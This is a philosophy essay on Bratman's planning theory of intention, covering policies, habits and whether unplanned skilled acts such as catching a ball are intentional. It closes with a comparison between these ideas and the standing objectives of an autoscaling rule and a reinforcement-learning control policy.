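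Bratman could also say that a state can have a purpose without serving it every time. Perhaps the woman does intend to wave, and her intention would lead her to rule out putting that hand in her pocket if she considered it. This is possible, but it shows only that spontaneous actions can involve intentions, not that they must.

Following Anscombe, Velleman considers whether the purpose of intentions is instead to let people know what they are doing, which a person can want even when she has nothing to coordinate. However, he ultimately rejects both this and the practical benefits as the original purpose of intentions. Bratman could not easily adopt the idea anyway, since he thinks people can intend to do things without believing that they will do them.

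The remaining reply is to accept that people sometimes act intentionally without any intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman allowed for this in 2000, and it fits his suspicion about the man who catches an unexpected ball. Intention then no longer unifies the three uses of the word that Anscombe distinguished. That loss seems acceptable, because the alternative is to credit people with plans that do nothing a plan is supposed to do. But if the catch is skilful, this reply makes claim (c) false.

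Most skilled acts are part of something the agent planned to do. The player planned to play the game, and some of her shots carry out a plan she made for it. But the man who caught the ball had made no plan that involved catching anything, so if an intention he already had covers his catch, it must be more general than any plan for that afternoon.

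## Policies as intentions

The player's policy of shooting whenever nobody is guarding her applies to every game she plays. Bratman treats policies like hers as intentions with general content, both in his 1987 book and in "Intention and Personal Policies" (1989). *Habit and Intention* (Douskos 2017) reports that his own example is a policy of buckling one's seat belt when driving. Such a policy is for a kind of circumstance and can lead to any number of particular intentions. Other policies are for recurring times, such as the policy of running every lunchtime that Owens (2017) discusses in *Habitual agency*.

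Suppose a driver called Ruth decided at twenty always to wear a seat belt, after reading how often belts save lives. She has hardly thought about it since. Bratman thinks much of the benefit of having a policy is that it spares people from repeating the same reflections on every occasion. The policy also let Ruth decide when she was calm rather than when she was late for work.

### Exceptions and temptations

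Bratman holds that people can decline to apply a policy on a particular occasion without giving it up. If a barn catches fire next to Ruth's car, she may drive away without stopping to buckle up. She still has her policy of wearing a seat belt, and she will wear it when she drives home. She could not have listed every such exception in advance.

Owens suggests that a policy has an "exclusion zone", a range of considerations that the person doesn't weigh. A runner with a sensible policy ignores a summer shower but reconsiders in a tropical storm. Similarly, Ruth ignores the creases the belt makes in her clothes, but not a fire in the barn. If she forgets to put the belt on, she has lapsed rather than made an exception, and by her own standards she has something to correct. She would abandon the policy only if she decided to stop wearing a belt, or to consider each trip on its merits from now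 on.

It is harder to say what she should do if she reconsiders and, for the moment, prefers an exception. Bratman, in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a man who likes wine with dinner but wants to work afterwards. A second glass would spoil the work, so he adopts a policy of having only one. Halfway through dinner, he finds that he values a second glass more than refusing it, just this once. People normally base their policies on what they value, so sticking to one against a present preference would usually be what Bratman calls "policy worship". But this man knows he would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks planning agents normally identify with how they will see things in the future, so expected regret can discredit a passing preference.

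This argument works better for wine than for seat belts. If Ruth is dressed for a wedding two streets away, she may prefer to leave the belt off, and she will almost certainly arrive safely and be glad that her dress is not creased. Expected regret therefore gives her little reason to keep to her policy, even though the policy is meant to avoid rare disasters. Bratman's second argument fits her case better, but it depends on his later account of policies about reasoning.

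### What else could explain the seat belt

A driver can wear a seat belt on every trip without having Ruth's policy. In some American cars of the early 1990s, a motor drew the shoulder belt across the driver when she closed the door. Her wearing it was a mere regularity, and she may have had no view about seat belts.

Another driver has no policy, only a desire to be safe and a desire to be comfortable, and on each trip she acts on the stronger one. Her desire for safety is usually stronger, but she hasn't decided in advance to wear the belt. Ruth has, so she can keep to her policy on a day when she has no particular desire to wear it.

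A third driver wears a seat belt because the law requires it and she dislikes fines. She takes it off when she turns onto a private road. The law applies to her even if she doesn't accept it or has never heard of it. To have a policy of obeying it, she would have to adopt one herself.

A character trait such as caution can also lead someone to wear a seat belt. But caution also affects how people climb ladders and take out loans, and nobody becomes cautious just by deciding to be. A cautious driver might even avoid seat belts because she is afraid of being trapped in a burning car. Owens argues that some traits motivate people differently from policies. His example is Sarah, who meets an author at a party who asks her about a chapter she disliked. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him the truth, although she sees no value in doing so on this occasion. Owens thinks that if she had only a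 policy of truthfulness, and realised that none of her reasons for adopting it applied here, sticking to it would make no sense. He therefore classes her truthfulness as a habit, which she can act on as long as she doesn't judge that truthfulness has no value.

Habits are the hardest to tell apart from policies, because people who follow a policy for years usually form a habit too. Owens finds one difference in how people acquire them. Someone adopts a policy of running every lunchtime for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as the benefits of regular exercise. But a person could get into the habit of walking every day by going out on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he has the habit, although he never chose to walk every day.

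This difference matters when the reasons no longer apply. If the runner adopted his policy to live five years longer, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, he can't make sense of today's run by citing the policy. The walker doesn't face this problem because he never had one set of reasons for the whole pattern. Likewise, if Ruth borrows an old car and learns that its belt isn't attached to anything, her reason for the policy no longer applies, but her hand will probably go to the buckle before she remembers.

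Douskos adds that people can have habits they don't know about, such as always shaving the right cheek first. They can also have habits they reject. A man trying to give up sugar may still put it in his tea, and it would be odd to call this his policy. Ruth, by contrast, can say that she always wears a belt, and why. If she drives off without it and notices at the first corner, she puts it on. A driver with only the habit might do the same, but she would have less reason to think she had made a mistake.

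### Policies about what counts as a reason

Ruth's policy concerns what she does, but Bratman later described policies about how people reason, which he calls self-governing policies. For example, Ruth might have a policy of giving no weight to the length of a trip when she thinks about safety. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) compares such policies to the decisions of a recruitment committee, which might agree to give great weight to an applicant's field, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore rank.

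Bratman uses policies to explain what it is to value something. People can recognise that many things are good without letting all of them affect their decisions. He thinks that, in the basic case, someone values a thing if she has a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the reasoning that leads her to act. So Ruth values safety if she has a policy of counting it as a reason when she decides what to do, not merely if she agrees that it is good.

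Bratman also holds that these policies speak for the agent, meaning that they help determine where she herself stands when her attitudes conflict. People can reasonably disown some of their attitudes, as when someone blurts out an insult and later says he didn't mean it. Frankfurt proposed that a desire is fully a person's own if she also wants to act on it. But as Millgram explains, she might disown that second desire too, and backing it with a third desire raises the same problem.

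Bratman avoids this regress by considering what policies do over time. He accepts a version of John Locke's view that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over the years, and Bratman takes this continuity to include lasting intentions as well as memories. A policy about what counts as a reason can shape decisions decades apart, so it contributes a great deal to this continuity. Bratman concludes that such a policy has a stronger claim to represent the person than a passing preference does, provided it doesn't conflict with her other policies of this kind. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he writes that the core features of human agency include forming plans and policies and seeing oneself as an agent who persists over time.

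This gives him his second argument about temptation. The diner's preference for a second glass concerns only tonight, whereas his policy organises what he does on many evenings. His policy therefore has more authority in determining where he stands, and it can be rational for him to follow it. The same applies to Ruth in her wedding clothes, whether or not she expects to regret leaving the belt off.

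Millgram doubts that a policy always has this authority. Professors sometimes follow a rule from a department meeting even though they think the matters it excludes are important, so the rule doesn't express what they think. Bratman denies this authority to policies that people hold only because doing so is expedient. But he also thinks that people need policies because their judgements about what is good leave many decisions open. In those cases, Millgram argues, people adopt a particular policy partly because it is expedient to have some policy or other.

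Ruth may think that safety and comfort both matter, and then settle how much weight to give each. Unlike the professors, she doesn't have to pretend that something she considers important is unimportant. A more serious problem is that a policy could last for decades only because its owner never dared to question it. Such a policy would organise her life as Bratman requires, but it is doubtful that it would reflect her own standpoint. It could still be an intention, just as someone can intend to do something that she will later disown.

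### Whether a policy is really an intention

Ruth's policy passes the same five tests as the player's plan. For example, she won't buy a vintage car without seat belts, and she gets a jammed buckle repaired, because of the policy. It seems arbitrary to deny that such a policy is an intention just because its content is general.

Ruth's policy is an intention to do something, namely to wear a belt when she drives, even though it doesn't name a particular action. Most plans don't name one either, including the player's plan to shoot early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "I intend that I walk home" can only report an intention about a general practice of getting home on foot, so ordinary English can express intentions of this kind.

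If one trip without a belt doesn't defeat Ruth's policy, it isn't clear what would count as carrying it out. Suppose she intended to wear a belt on every trip. After a single lapse, she would know that she could no longer do this, and on Bratman's view she could not rationally go on intending it. But drivers who forget once don't have to drop their policy, so what she intends must be looser than "every trip". Similarly, Douskos says that we describe habits best with sentences like "she walks before breakfast", which can be true of someone who sometimes stays in bed. Ruth intends "she wears a belt when she drives" to be true of her in this sense. She acts on this intention each time she buckles up, but she never finishes carrying it out.

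This answer leaves vague how many lapses she can have before she fails to do what she intends. But ordinary intentions can be equally vague. Someone who intends to stay in touch with a friend has no exact number of letters in mind, yet we don't usually doubt that he has an intention.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Sergio Tenenbaum accepts this vagueness but explains it without giving intentions for the future a special role. In *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), he argues that a theory of rationality should start from actions that take time, not from momentary attitudes such as preferences or decisions. Many of these actions have gaps. Someone baking a cake turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a while and then measures the flour. Listening to the radio is not a means of baking the cake, but the baking still limits what she can do in the gap. If a friend asks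 for help moving house, she will say she can't because she is baking.

Bratman would say that her intention rules out helping the friend. Tenenbaum thinks it is enough to say that she is pursuing the end of baking a cake and that helping would be incompatible with it. He therefore thinks a theory of rationality can do without future-directed intentions. As Paul (2023) explains in *Rational powers and inaction*, Tenenbaum treats intending to do something later as an action that begins with a gap. A policy of calling one's mother every week is then no different, for these purposes, from pursuing the end of calling her every week. Likewise, Ruth would be engaged in a single action of wearing a belt when she drives, which has lasted since she was twenty and consists mostly of gaps.

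This explains why small departures don't defeat a policy. There is no particular millisecond at which the baker has to turn off the radio, and one more millisecond of listening never ruins the cake, but if she keeps listening there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that she could be rational at every moment of the afternoon and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole. Similarly, one day off won't stop someone from finishing a novel, but too many will. She may need a stricter policy, such as writing 300 words a day, to prevent this. If she is too strict, however, she won't make reasonable exceptions, such as going out on the one sunny day in March.

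One of Paul's two objections is to Tenenbaum's claim that an agent can be perfectly rational while making arbitrary changes of mind, as long as she doesn't make too many. Paul replies that people who allow themselves a few exceptions tend to take more than a few, so the best way to achieve an acceptable pattern may be to treat every lapse as a problem. This is a good reason for Ruth to be strict, since each trip without a seat belt feels harmless but carries some risk. It does not show that her strict policy is an attitude rather than an extended action, because Tenenbaum can say that Ruth is pursuing a stricter end.

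Her other objection bears directly on whether every intention is an action under way. Suppose I intend to walk to the library if Ivy is there, and I haven't moved from the sofa because I don't know whether she is. It is hard to believe I am already walking to the library. Conditional intentions raise the same problem for Thompson's view that intending is being in progress. Ruth's policy is conditional too. She can keep it even if she sells her car and doesn't drive for three years, but it is hard to say what she is doing during that time. Tenenbaum can call this a long gap, but an action that consists entirely of a gap seems to be no more than having an end.

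Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues that his approach is simpler. Everyone needs rational requirements on actions and on judgements about what one ought to do, and adding requirements on future-directed intentions would complicate the theory. He also argues that these additional requirements are often superfluous. If I judge that I ought to be in Paris in November, and tickets are available only in October, I already have to buy one then, whether or not I have formed an intention. Similarly, if Ruth judges that she ought to wear a belt, her policy may add nothing to what rationality requires of her.

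Tenenbaum and Bratman disagree most clearly about cases in which someone could reasonably choose either way. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man decides to stay, then changes his mind because he still cannot compare the two values. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman argues that the young man governs himself at each moment, but less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision. Tenenbaum sees no good justification for a requirement to persist in such cases. I think an intention separate from action matters most here, since no judgement favours one choice and the young man may not yet have acted on either.

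The two views, however, lead to much the same result on the question about skill. Tenenbaum accepts that anyone who acts has at least one intention in acting. If Ruth's policy is an extended action, she buckles up with the intention of wearing a belt when she drives. Bratman would cite the same intention but say that she already had it before she got into the car.

### From the policy to this morning's drive

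On Tuesday morning, Ruth gets into her car and fastens her seat belt while thinking about a meeting. Her policy of buckling up when she drives is not specifically about Tuesday or this belt. The policy may have to produce a new intention to buckle up now, or it may be enough without one.

Randolph Clarke thinks that a policy produces a new intention. In his example, which Douskos discusses, Sam has a policy of shaving every workday. When Sam finishes breakfast, he acquires an intention to go to the bathroom and shave. He acquires it out of habit, so he doesn't have to form a further belief that shaving now is the way to carry out his policy. Bratman likewise says that policies lead to "policy-based" intentions. This answer is attractive because it explains how a general intention can control a particular movement. It also allows for exceptions, since Ruth could have her policy on the morning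 of the fire without acquiring an intention to buckle up.

But a regress threatens if we say that she has to apply her policy in order to acquire the new intention:

1. Ruth buckles up intentionally today only if she has a new intention to buckle up today.
2. She gets that intention by applying her policy to today's drive.
3. Applying her policy is itself something she does intentionally, since she could have made an exception.
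4. So she also needs a new intention to apply her policy today.

If she gets this further intention by applying another policy, such as a policy of following her policies, she needs yet another intention to apply that one. This regress would never end, so she would never get to the belt.

Clarke can deny the third step, because on his account Sam acquires his intention without doing anything to form it, as Al does at his office door. This stops the regress, but it also weakens the reason for believing in the new intention. If Ruth's policy can automatically produce an intention when she sits down in the car, it might just as well produce the movement directly.

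Douskos raises a related objection. If people automatically acquire intentions to shave, dress and tie their shoelaces, he sees no principled reason to deny them an intention for each finger movement. Clarke would answer that tying one's shoelaces is a basic act, meaning one done without doing anything else as a means to it, and that the finger movements need no intentions of their own. Douskos replies that a whole morning routine might then be a single basic act, because habit guides all of it. On either view, we lose the difference between the steps of a routine and the movements that make up each step.

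The stuck gear lever test helps to restore the difference between fastening the belt and using the right thumb to do it. If the belt jams, Ruth will keep trying or take another car, but if her right thumb is sore, she will just use her left hand. This gives Clarke a reason to limit how many intentions to attribute to her. But the test doesn't show that Ruth had a new intention, since her policy alone would explain why she keeps trying.

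Habitual slips are also a problem for automatically acquired intentions. Douskos argues that if habit gave an absent-minded driver an intention to drive to work, he would be taking the wrong turning intentionally, which almost everyone denies. Clarke could reply that only a policy produces intentions, and that the driver acted from mere habit. But a slip can look just like an ordinary case. If Ruth sits in her parked car to make a phone call and finds that she has buckled up, she did it out of habit, since her policy covers only driving. She might also have buckled up out of habit on Tuesday, even though her policy applied then.

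Ruth therefore follows her policy only if it affects how she acts. It can do so even when she puts on her seat belt out of habit, provided she would leave it off in an emergency and would put it on at the first corner if she had forgotten it. When the policy controls her habit in this way, she is following it, and I see no need for an additional intention. Her policy already specifies when to act, so she only has to notice that she is about to drive. She doesn't notice this on purpose, so noticing needs no intention of its own and no regress begins. The experiment on if-then plans with unseen cues makes this more believable.

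The policy can move Ruth's hand despite being general, because what she sees and her motor representations can supply the details, as they must for any plan that leaves them open. Bratman himself says that when a person intends to do something later, she expects that intention to persist and lead to an updated intention when the time comes. On an ordinary drive, Ruth may update the policy just by continuing to hold it and recognising that it covers this occasion. When she considers whether to make an exception on the way to the wedding, she probably does form a separate intention about that trip.

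If the player's policy of shooting when unguarded gives her a new intention each time, she satisfies (c) whenever she acts on it. If the policy is enough by itself, she clearly satisfies (d), but she satisfies (c) only if a policy, once she recognises that it applies, counts as an intention about what she is doing now. It seems reasonable to count it as one when she catches the ball, sees that nobody is near her and shoots because of that.

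## Whether a standing intention can make an unplanned act intentional

Ruth decided to wear a seat belt and can say when and why, but hardly anyone has decided what to do when someone unexpectedly throws them a ball. In a footnote to his 1984 paper, Bratman imagines that you do this to him and he reaches up and catches the ball. He thinks he catches it intentionally, "but perhaps my catching it involves no intention to do something."

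He thinks of intentions as states that people plan with, and it isn't obvious that a sudden catch involves one. The lack of an intention before the ball was in the air doesn't worry him, since he accepts that people can intend to do something now without having intended it earlier. He wonders whether a general intention to protect himself from flying objects could explain why the catch is intentional. He would already have this intention, so he would not need to form one while the ball was on its way. He leaves the question open because he has no full account of motivational potential, that is, of which acts people can do intentionally in carrying out a given intention.

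The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bratman's 1987 discussion of spontaneous action for the point that an act may need guidance but not an intention to guide it. Bratman allowed intentional action without intention in a 2000 paper. He describes people there as purposive agents who are also planners, which leaves room for acts that have a purpose but carry out no plan.

The general intention is still worth testing, because if it explains the catch, the catch is not a counterexample to (d). The catch is then not a counterexample to (c) either, as long as an intention someone has held for years can also be about what he is doing now.

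### Acts within a larger act

An intention can make an act intentional even if the act isn't part of what the person intends. Bratman's example is his own jump shot. He knows he has to stop on his left foot, but he intends only to shoot, perhaps as part of a plan to score and then steal the ball when the other team throws it back in. He thinks people's plans are usually only as detailed as their skills require. A beginner may need an intention about her footwork, but a good shooter doesn't.

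Bratman is most confident that he stops on his left foot intentionally if he also notices that he is doing it and it matters to him, perhaps because he recently injured the foot and should go easy on it. Neither condition is true of the basketball player on an ordinary night, so her footwork is less clearly intentional than his.

Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, describes a similar example from Randolph Clarke. Sue improvises a dance to the Grateful Dead, using movements she has learned over the years by playing with a hula hoop, copying her older sister and trying to dance to music. When the music starts, she intends to dance, and Clarke thinks this intention activates a suitable sequence of motor schemas. If she swings her hips in a way she learned with the hoop, then on Clarke's view she does it intentionally even though she didn't plan to, because her intention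 to dance started the movement and kept it going.

Clarke was answering David-Hillel Ruben, who argued that causal theories of action require far too many mental states. A man shaving pulls the razor from cheek to chin many times. If each stroke is an action only because a belief and a desire about that stroke caused it, he must have many beliefs about strokes, and Ruben thinks he typically has none. A single intention to shave avoids this problem.

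Markos Valaris thinks such a broad intention explains too little. According to *Motor intentions and non-observational knowledge of action*, he objects that people know what they are doing in more detail than the intention contains, and know it without observing themselves. For example, someone tying her shoelaces seems to know that she is pulling a loop through. A defender of the causal theory can reply that she is carrying out a hierarchy of intentions, some more detailed than others. But the typing experiments suggest that people often don't know the details of their actions in this way.

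Sue's intention lasts for a song, whereas an intention to protect oneself might last a lifetime. But if Sue's intention can make many unplanned movements intentional within a few minutes, it is not obvious why an intention to protect oneself couldn't do the same for a catch every few years.

### The argument from standing intentions

Applied to the man who catches the ball, the argument is:

1. He has a standing intention to protect himself from flying objects.
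2. Catching the ball serves that intention.
3. The intention helps to cause the catch and to sustain it until the ball is in his hand.
4. If an act serves a person's intention, and the intention helps to cause and sustain it, the person does it intentionally.
5. So he catches the ball intentionally.

According to the third premise, the standing intention plays the role that intentions usually play in action. Shepherd holds that an intention starts a bodily action and, by persisting, helps to sustain and guide the action until it is complete.

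Without the third premise, the argument would imply that some reflexes are intentional. The man may also blink as the ball comes towards him, and Bratman contrasts the catch with this blink, which he calls mere reflex behaviour. Blinking protects the eyes, so it serves an intention to protect oneself at least as well as the catch does. An act can therefore serve an intention without being intentional. The third premise excludes the blink because people blink at approaching objects whether or not they intend to protect themselves. For example, a patient who has agreed to keep her eyes open for an optician still blinks at the puff of air.

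Some bodily reactions, however, do depend on an intention. Felletti and Douskos both discuss an objection that Valaris made to Clarke. When someone carries out an intention to swim a lap, her heart beats faster. This helps her swim by supplying the extra oxygen her muscles need, and it continues as long as she swims. The fourth premise implies that she raises her heart rate intentionally, which seems false.

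Clarke could say that motor schemas produce her strokes but not her heartbeat. Valaris asks why the system that regulates the heart does not count as a motor schema, given that people have no conscious access to either. Felletti thinks further research might answer this. But even if physiologists could distinguish the two systems, we would still need to know why only one produces things that people do intentionally.

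### What to add to the argument

The argument needs a further condition that the catch meets but the heartbeat doesn't. It is not enough to require that the person would not do the act if she dropped the intention, because the heartbeat meets that condition too. A goalkeeper intends throughout a match to keep the ball out of her goal. If she hears the whistle for offside just before a striker shoots, she may let the ball go past her, which suggests that her saves depend on her intention. But the swimmer's heartbeat also depends on her intention, since it slows after she decides to stop.

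It is also hard to apply to the man with the ball, because people rarely stop wanting to protect themselves. The closest case is one where he has a reason to leave the ball alone, such as a game in which he loses a point for touching it. If he knows this and catches the ball anyway, then groans, he probably caught it from habit or reflex, whatever his general intentions.

A better condition is control. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, holds that nobody acts intentionally without exercising control. The swimmer can shorten her stroke during the lap just by choosing to, but she can't slow her heart that way. Control doesn't require constant correction. In Frankfurt's example, a driver who lets his car coast downhill is guiding it as long as he is satisfied with its speed and direction and ready to intervene. According to Felletti, Bill Pollard calls this ability to intervene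 "intervention control". It isn't sufficient by itself, since what a machine does is not a factory worker's action even if she can switch it off at any time.

The man who catches the ball has some control of this kind. If he sees that the ball is really a cactus, he may pull his hand away. He has little time, because a ball thrown across a room may arrive in half a second, but he has more control over the catch than over the blink.

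The argument could also require that the man be able to answer Anscombe's question "Why?" He might say "You threw it to me" or "It was going to hit the lamp". If we ask why he blinked, he can only say that he couldn't help it. Similarly, "because I'm swimming" gives the cause of a fast heartbeat but not the swimmer's reason for having one.

Ruben proposed other tests for whether a movement is an action: whether the person did it on purpose, whether she could be responsible for it if a law prohibited it, and whether it feels controlled and effortful. Felletti finds these tests weak. A man who is shaving may not know how to answer if asked whether he brought the razor from cheek to chin on purpose. She also thinks we must know whether a movement was an action before deciding whether the person is responsible for it. Like Valaris, she thinks "Why?" is a better question. She gives more weight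 to control than to the feeling of control, since drivers can feel in control just before they crash.

Requiring both control and an answer to "Why?" separates the catch from the blink and the heartbeat, but neither condition refers to a standing intention. The man guides his hand by watching the ball, and his answer, "You threw it to me," doesn't refer to protecting himself. Once we add conditions that exclude the heartbeat, it is no longer clear what the standing intention contributes.

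### Whether the intention could guide the catch

One answer is that control requires a standard of success, which the intention provides. If control means making one's behaviour match a plan, as Shepherd holds, we can't say the man controls the catch until we know what he intends.

However, an intention to protect himself is too general to provide the standard. Shepherd raises a similar problem about decisions. Late in a game in the 1987 NBA Finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot but decided not to take it, because he was rather far from the basket and there were six seconds left. Before he decided, he intended only to decide what to do, and that intention couldn't guide him towards keeping the ball. A policy of doing whatever is best wouldn't have helped, because he would still have had to work out what was best. Similarly, the man could also protect himself by ducking or stepping aside,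 so his intention to protect himself doesn't explain why he catches the ball.

Shepherd thinks people control their decisions through attention and skill at deliberating. A defender of the standing intention could likewise say that the man's skill fills in what the intention leaves out. He has caught many balls, and his movement system can probably supply the details. This is plausible, but it means his skill explains most of what he does. It also suggests a motor representation of grasping the ball, or a desire to catch it, could set the standard just as well as the intention.

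The man probably does not have the general intention. Two of Bratman's five tests for an intention are that it settles a question and rules out incompatible options. The man has probably never settled what to do about flying objects, because the question has never come up. If he intended to protect himself from them, an invitation to play volleyball should seem to conflict with that intention, yet most people readily accept such invitations. They would rather not be hit, but they weigh this against the fun of playing, as they do with other desires. We could say that he intends to protect himself only from dangerous objects, but that intention would not cover a friend's gentle throw.

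The goalkeeper, by contrast, has settled on keeping the ball out, and she stays near her goal even when she might rather join the attack. If a shot bounces off a defender and reaches her from an unexpected direction, her unplanned save still carries out that intention. A standing intention can therefore make an unplanned act intentional, but the man in Bratman's footnote probably doesn't have one that would make his act intentional.

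### Objections from habit

Douskos argues that intentions can't explain everything people do from habit. He raises three objections to explaining habitual acts by intentions that people acquire automatically, but these objections also bear on standing intentions.

The first is about slips like the absent-minded driver's wrong turning. Suppose a writer has resolved not to answer her phone until she finishes a paper, but grabs it as soon as it rings. Douskos points out that any intention behind this would conflict with her resolution. In other cases, the intention would conflict with the person's beliefs, as when a driver takes his usual road while knowing that it is closed. But Douskos thinks these people are inattentive rather than irrational.

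Santiago Amaya argues that someone who slips still acts on an intention. For example, a driver who forgets to stop at the supermarket still intends to drive home. Felletti replies that this doesn't explain every slip. Evelyn, for instance, decides to spend Sunday in a park outside the city, which means taking bus 54, but she absent-mindedly boards bus 32, which takes her to work on weekdays. Her intention to go to the park doesn't explain why she boards that bus.

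A better reply is that a standing intention, like Ruth's policy, makes an act intentional only if it controls the act. The writer normally intends to answer her phone, but she made an exception today, and her hand moved anyway.

Douskos's second objection is the dilemma he posed for Clarke, that either each finger movement needs its own intention or a whole morning routine needs only one. If a standing intention to get ready for work covers everything a person does before leaving the house, then putting on her shoes is related to that intention in the same way as bending a finger. Douskos thinks this fails to capture the fact that she puts on her shoes for a reason, namely that she is going to work. The stuck gear lever test partly distinguishes the two, since she would look for a missing shoe.

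His third objection concerns habits that people reject or don't know they have, such as often interrupting others. If Douskos is right that people sometimes act on these habits intentionally, then standing intentions can't explain every unplanned act that is intentional. The objection doesn't affect the goalkeeper's case, because she knows what she intends.

Ellen Fridland defends automatic intentions with the example of brushing her teeth. She believes she often forms the intention without thinking as she approaches the sink, and argues that she must have one because she doesn't brush her teeth accidentally. Douskos replies that this follows only if everything people do non-accidentally comes from an intention, which is the claim in dispute.

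### Subsidiary acts that come from habit

Felletti extends the objection to skilled action, arguing that many subsidiary acts are themselves habitual. Drawing on Dreyfus's stages of learning, she says that a practised driver changes gear because the car has reached a certain speed, and a swimmer begins a stroke because she has just finished the last one. Felletti thinks the situation and the habit are enough to explain these acts, without a mental state that causes them.

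Part of Felletti's case is an experiment in which Neal and colleagues gave either fresh or week-old popcorn to people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema. She reports that neither the popcorn's freshness nor the participants' hunger made much difference to how much they ate. They ate more in a cinema than in a meeting room, and more with their dominant hand than with the other. She argues that an intention always includes a motive, so if people can act from habit without a motive, they can also act without an intention.

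The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because it measured how much people ate, not what they intended. Someone who has decided to eat popcorn during a film may keep eating after she stops enjoying it, just as Ruth fastens her belt on days when she has no particular desire to. We should expect an intention to persist through small changes in what a person wants.

Neil Roughley argues that at least some habitual acts come from intentions. When the alarm rings, a person may form an intention to get up out of habit, and one sign of that intention is what she would think if someone tried to keep her in bed. Felletti answers that her reluctance to stay may only show how strong the habit is, or that the interruption has made her think about what to do. The case fits both Roughley's explanation and Felletti's, so it doesn't settle whether she had an intention before the interruption.

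Even if Felletti is right about the individual strokes, the swimmer's intention still matters. However strong the habit, one stroke leads to another only while the swimmer means to keep swimming. Felletti allows for this, since she says that an intention to do something else can interrupt a habit. She also accepts that not all subsidiary acts are habitual. Sue may respond to the music with a movement she has never made before, so she can't be making it out of habit. Felletti's argument therefore gives a reason to deny that each subsidiary act needs its own intention, but not to deny that the whole performance needs one.

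### The costs of each answer

Calling the man's lasting desire not to be hit an intention would keep a link between intention and intentional action, and so save claim (d), but only by removing what made plans and policies different from desires. People would then have intentions that settle nothing and that they never use in planning. Claim (d) would also become trivial, since nearly everyone always wants to be safe and comfortable, and almost any act would therefore serve some standing intention.

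Felletti prefers to say that habitual acts are actions that people control, but that they are not intentional. She takes the category of non-intentional action from the philosopher Chan. In her example, Irene checks her email whenever she turns on her computer at work. If someone interrupted Irene, she could say at once what she was doing, and Chan would take this as a sign that she was acting rather than just moving. Felletti's view lets causal theorists keep their account of intentional action, and we don't have to say that people do things intentionally without intending anything.

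However, her view requires us to deny that Irene checks her email intentionally. Douskos points out that people usually have reasons for their habitual actions, know what those reasons are and are responsible for those actions. If Irene can say that she is checking whether a client has replied, she has answered the question "Why?" The man who caught the ball would also be surprised to hear that he didn't catch it on purpose.

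The remaining option is to accept that people sometimes act intentionally without an intention. Intention then no longer unifies Anscombe's three uses of the word, and we need another explanation of how the man's reason for catching the ball leads him to catch it.

Di Nucci offers such an account, on which a person does something intentionally if she guides it under the relevant description. According to Felletti, he thinks she can do this without knowing that the description applies, as long as we could reasonably expect her to find out. Lieke Asma objects that this makes too many acts intentional. If there have been many burglaries in a woman's neighbourhood, we might expect her to check for prowlers before she turns on the light. On Di Nucci's view, if she doesn't check and there is a prowler outside, she alerts him intentionally. Felletti suggests requiring instead that the person know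 what will normally result from her act. With that change, the account correctly implies that the woman doesn't alert the prowler intentionally, and that the man catches the ball intentionally, since he knows he is catching it.

Bratman suggested limiting his own theory in a similar way, so that the central cases of intentional action involve an intention but not all cases do. He added that an act of will might distinguish the catch from the blink. Limiting the theory seems to require the smallest change. We give up a general rule, but only for brief acts that people do without warning and that leave them nothing to plan. The other answers would change what we say about intentions, or about habitual acts, in ordinary cases as well.

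### What remains of claims (c) and (d)

If the man catches the ball skilfully without intending to do anything relevant, claim (c) is false. Catching is a skill, since small children are bad at it and improve with practice. The fencer who parries her niece's toy sword may be a better example, because her movement shows years of training. Claim (d) is also false if neither the man nor the fencer has a plan or policy that covers what they do, and a general desire not to be hit doesn't count as one.

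Most skilled acts aren't among these exceptions, because people usually exercise their skills while doing something they set out to do. When the basketball player grabs a loose ball, she is carrying out her intention to play the game, even though she had no plan for that ball. Similarly, when she plants her left foot, she is carrying out her intention to shoot. She could land more gently if the foot were sore, and if someone asked why she stopped on it, she could say that she was shooting. She therefore probably plants it intentionally without intending to plant it, and both (c) and (d) are true of her. But if a team-mate tosses her some keys in the car park after the game, she may catch them just as skilfully without any relevant intention. She intends to walk to her car, but catching the keys isn't part of that.

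## Standing objectives in machines compared with plans and policies

Bratman's five tests for an intention concern what a state does, so we can apply them to machines without first deciding whether machines have minds. Many artificial systems have a standing objective, a goal or instruction that continues to guide them across many separate actions. Suppose a company wants its website to respond in under 200 milliseconds throughout November. Its engineers could design a system for this in at least four ways.

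The simplest version is a program that follows a fixed rule. It adds a server whenever the average response time over the last minute passes 180 milliseconds, and removes one whenever the average stays under 100 for an hour. An engineer chose 180 with the figure of 200 milliseconds in mind, but 200 appears nowhere in the rule. She is the one who intends to keep the site fast. Like the motor that drew the seat belt across the driver in some older cars, the program reliably does what someone else intended.

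### Control policies

The engineers could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. What it learns is a control policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to each state. If *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions, a control policy is a function

π: *S* → *A*

or, if it leaves something to chance, a set of probabilities π(*a* | *s*) that add up to 1 for each state *s*. For the website, a state might consist of the traffic, the number of servers and the response time. The actions might be adding a server, removing one and doing nothing. Training looks for the control policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less:

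E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for each server the system adds and 10 points for each slow spell. In one state, the chance of a slow spell is 30 per cent if the system does nothing and 5 per cent if it adds a server. If we look only one step ahead, doing nothing loses 3 points on average and adding a server loses 1.5, so the trained system adds one. In a quieter state, where the chances are 10 and 5 per cent, doing nothing loses 1 point and adding a server loses 1.5, so the system does nothing. In every state it weighs speed against saving money, much like a person who merely wants both.

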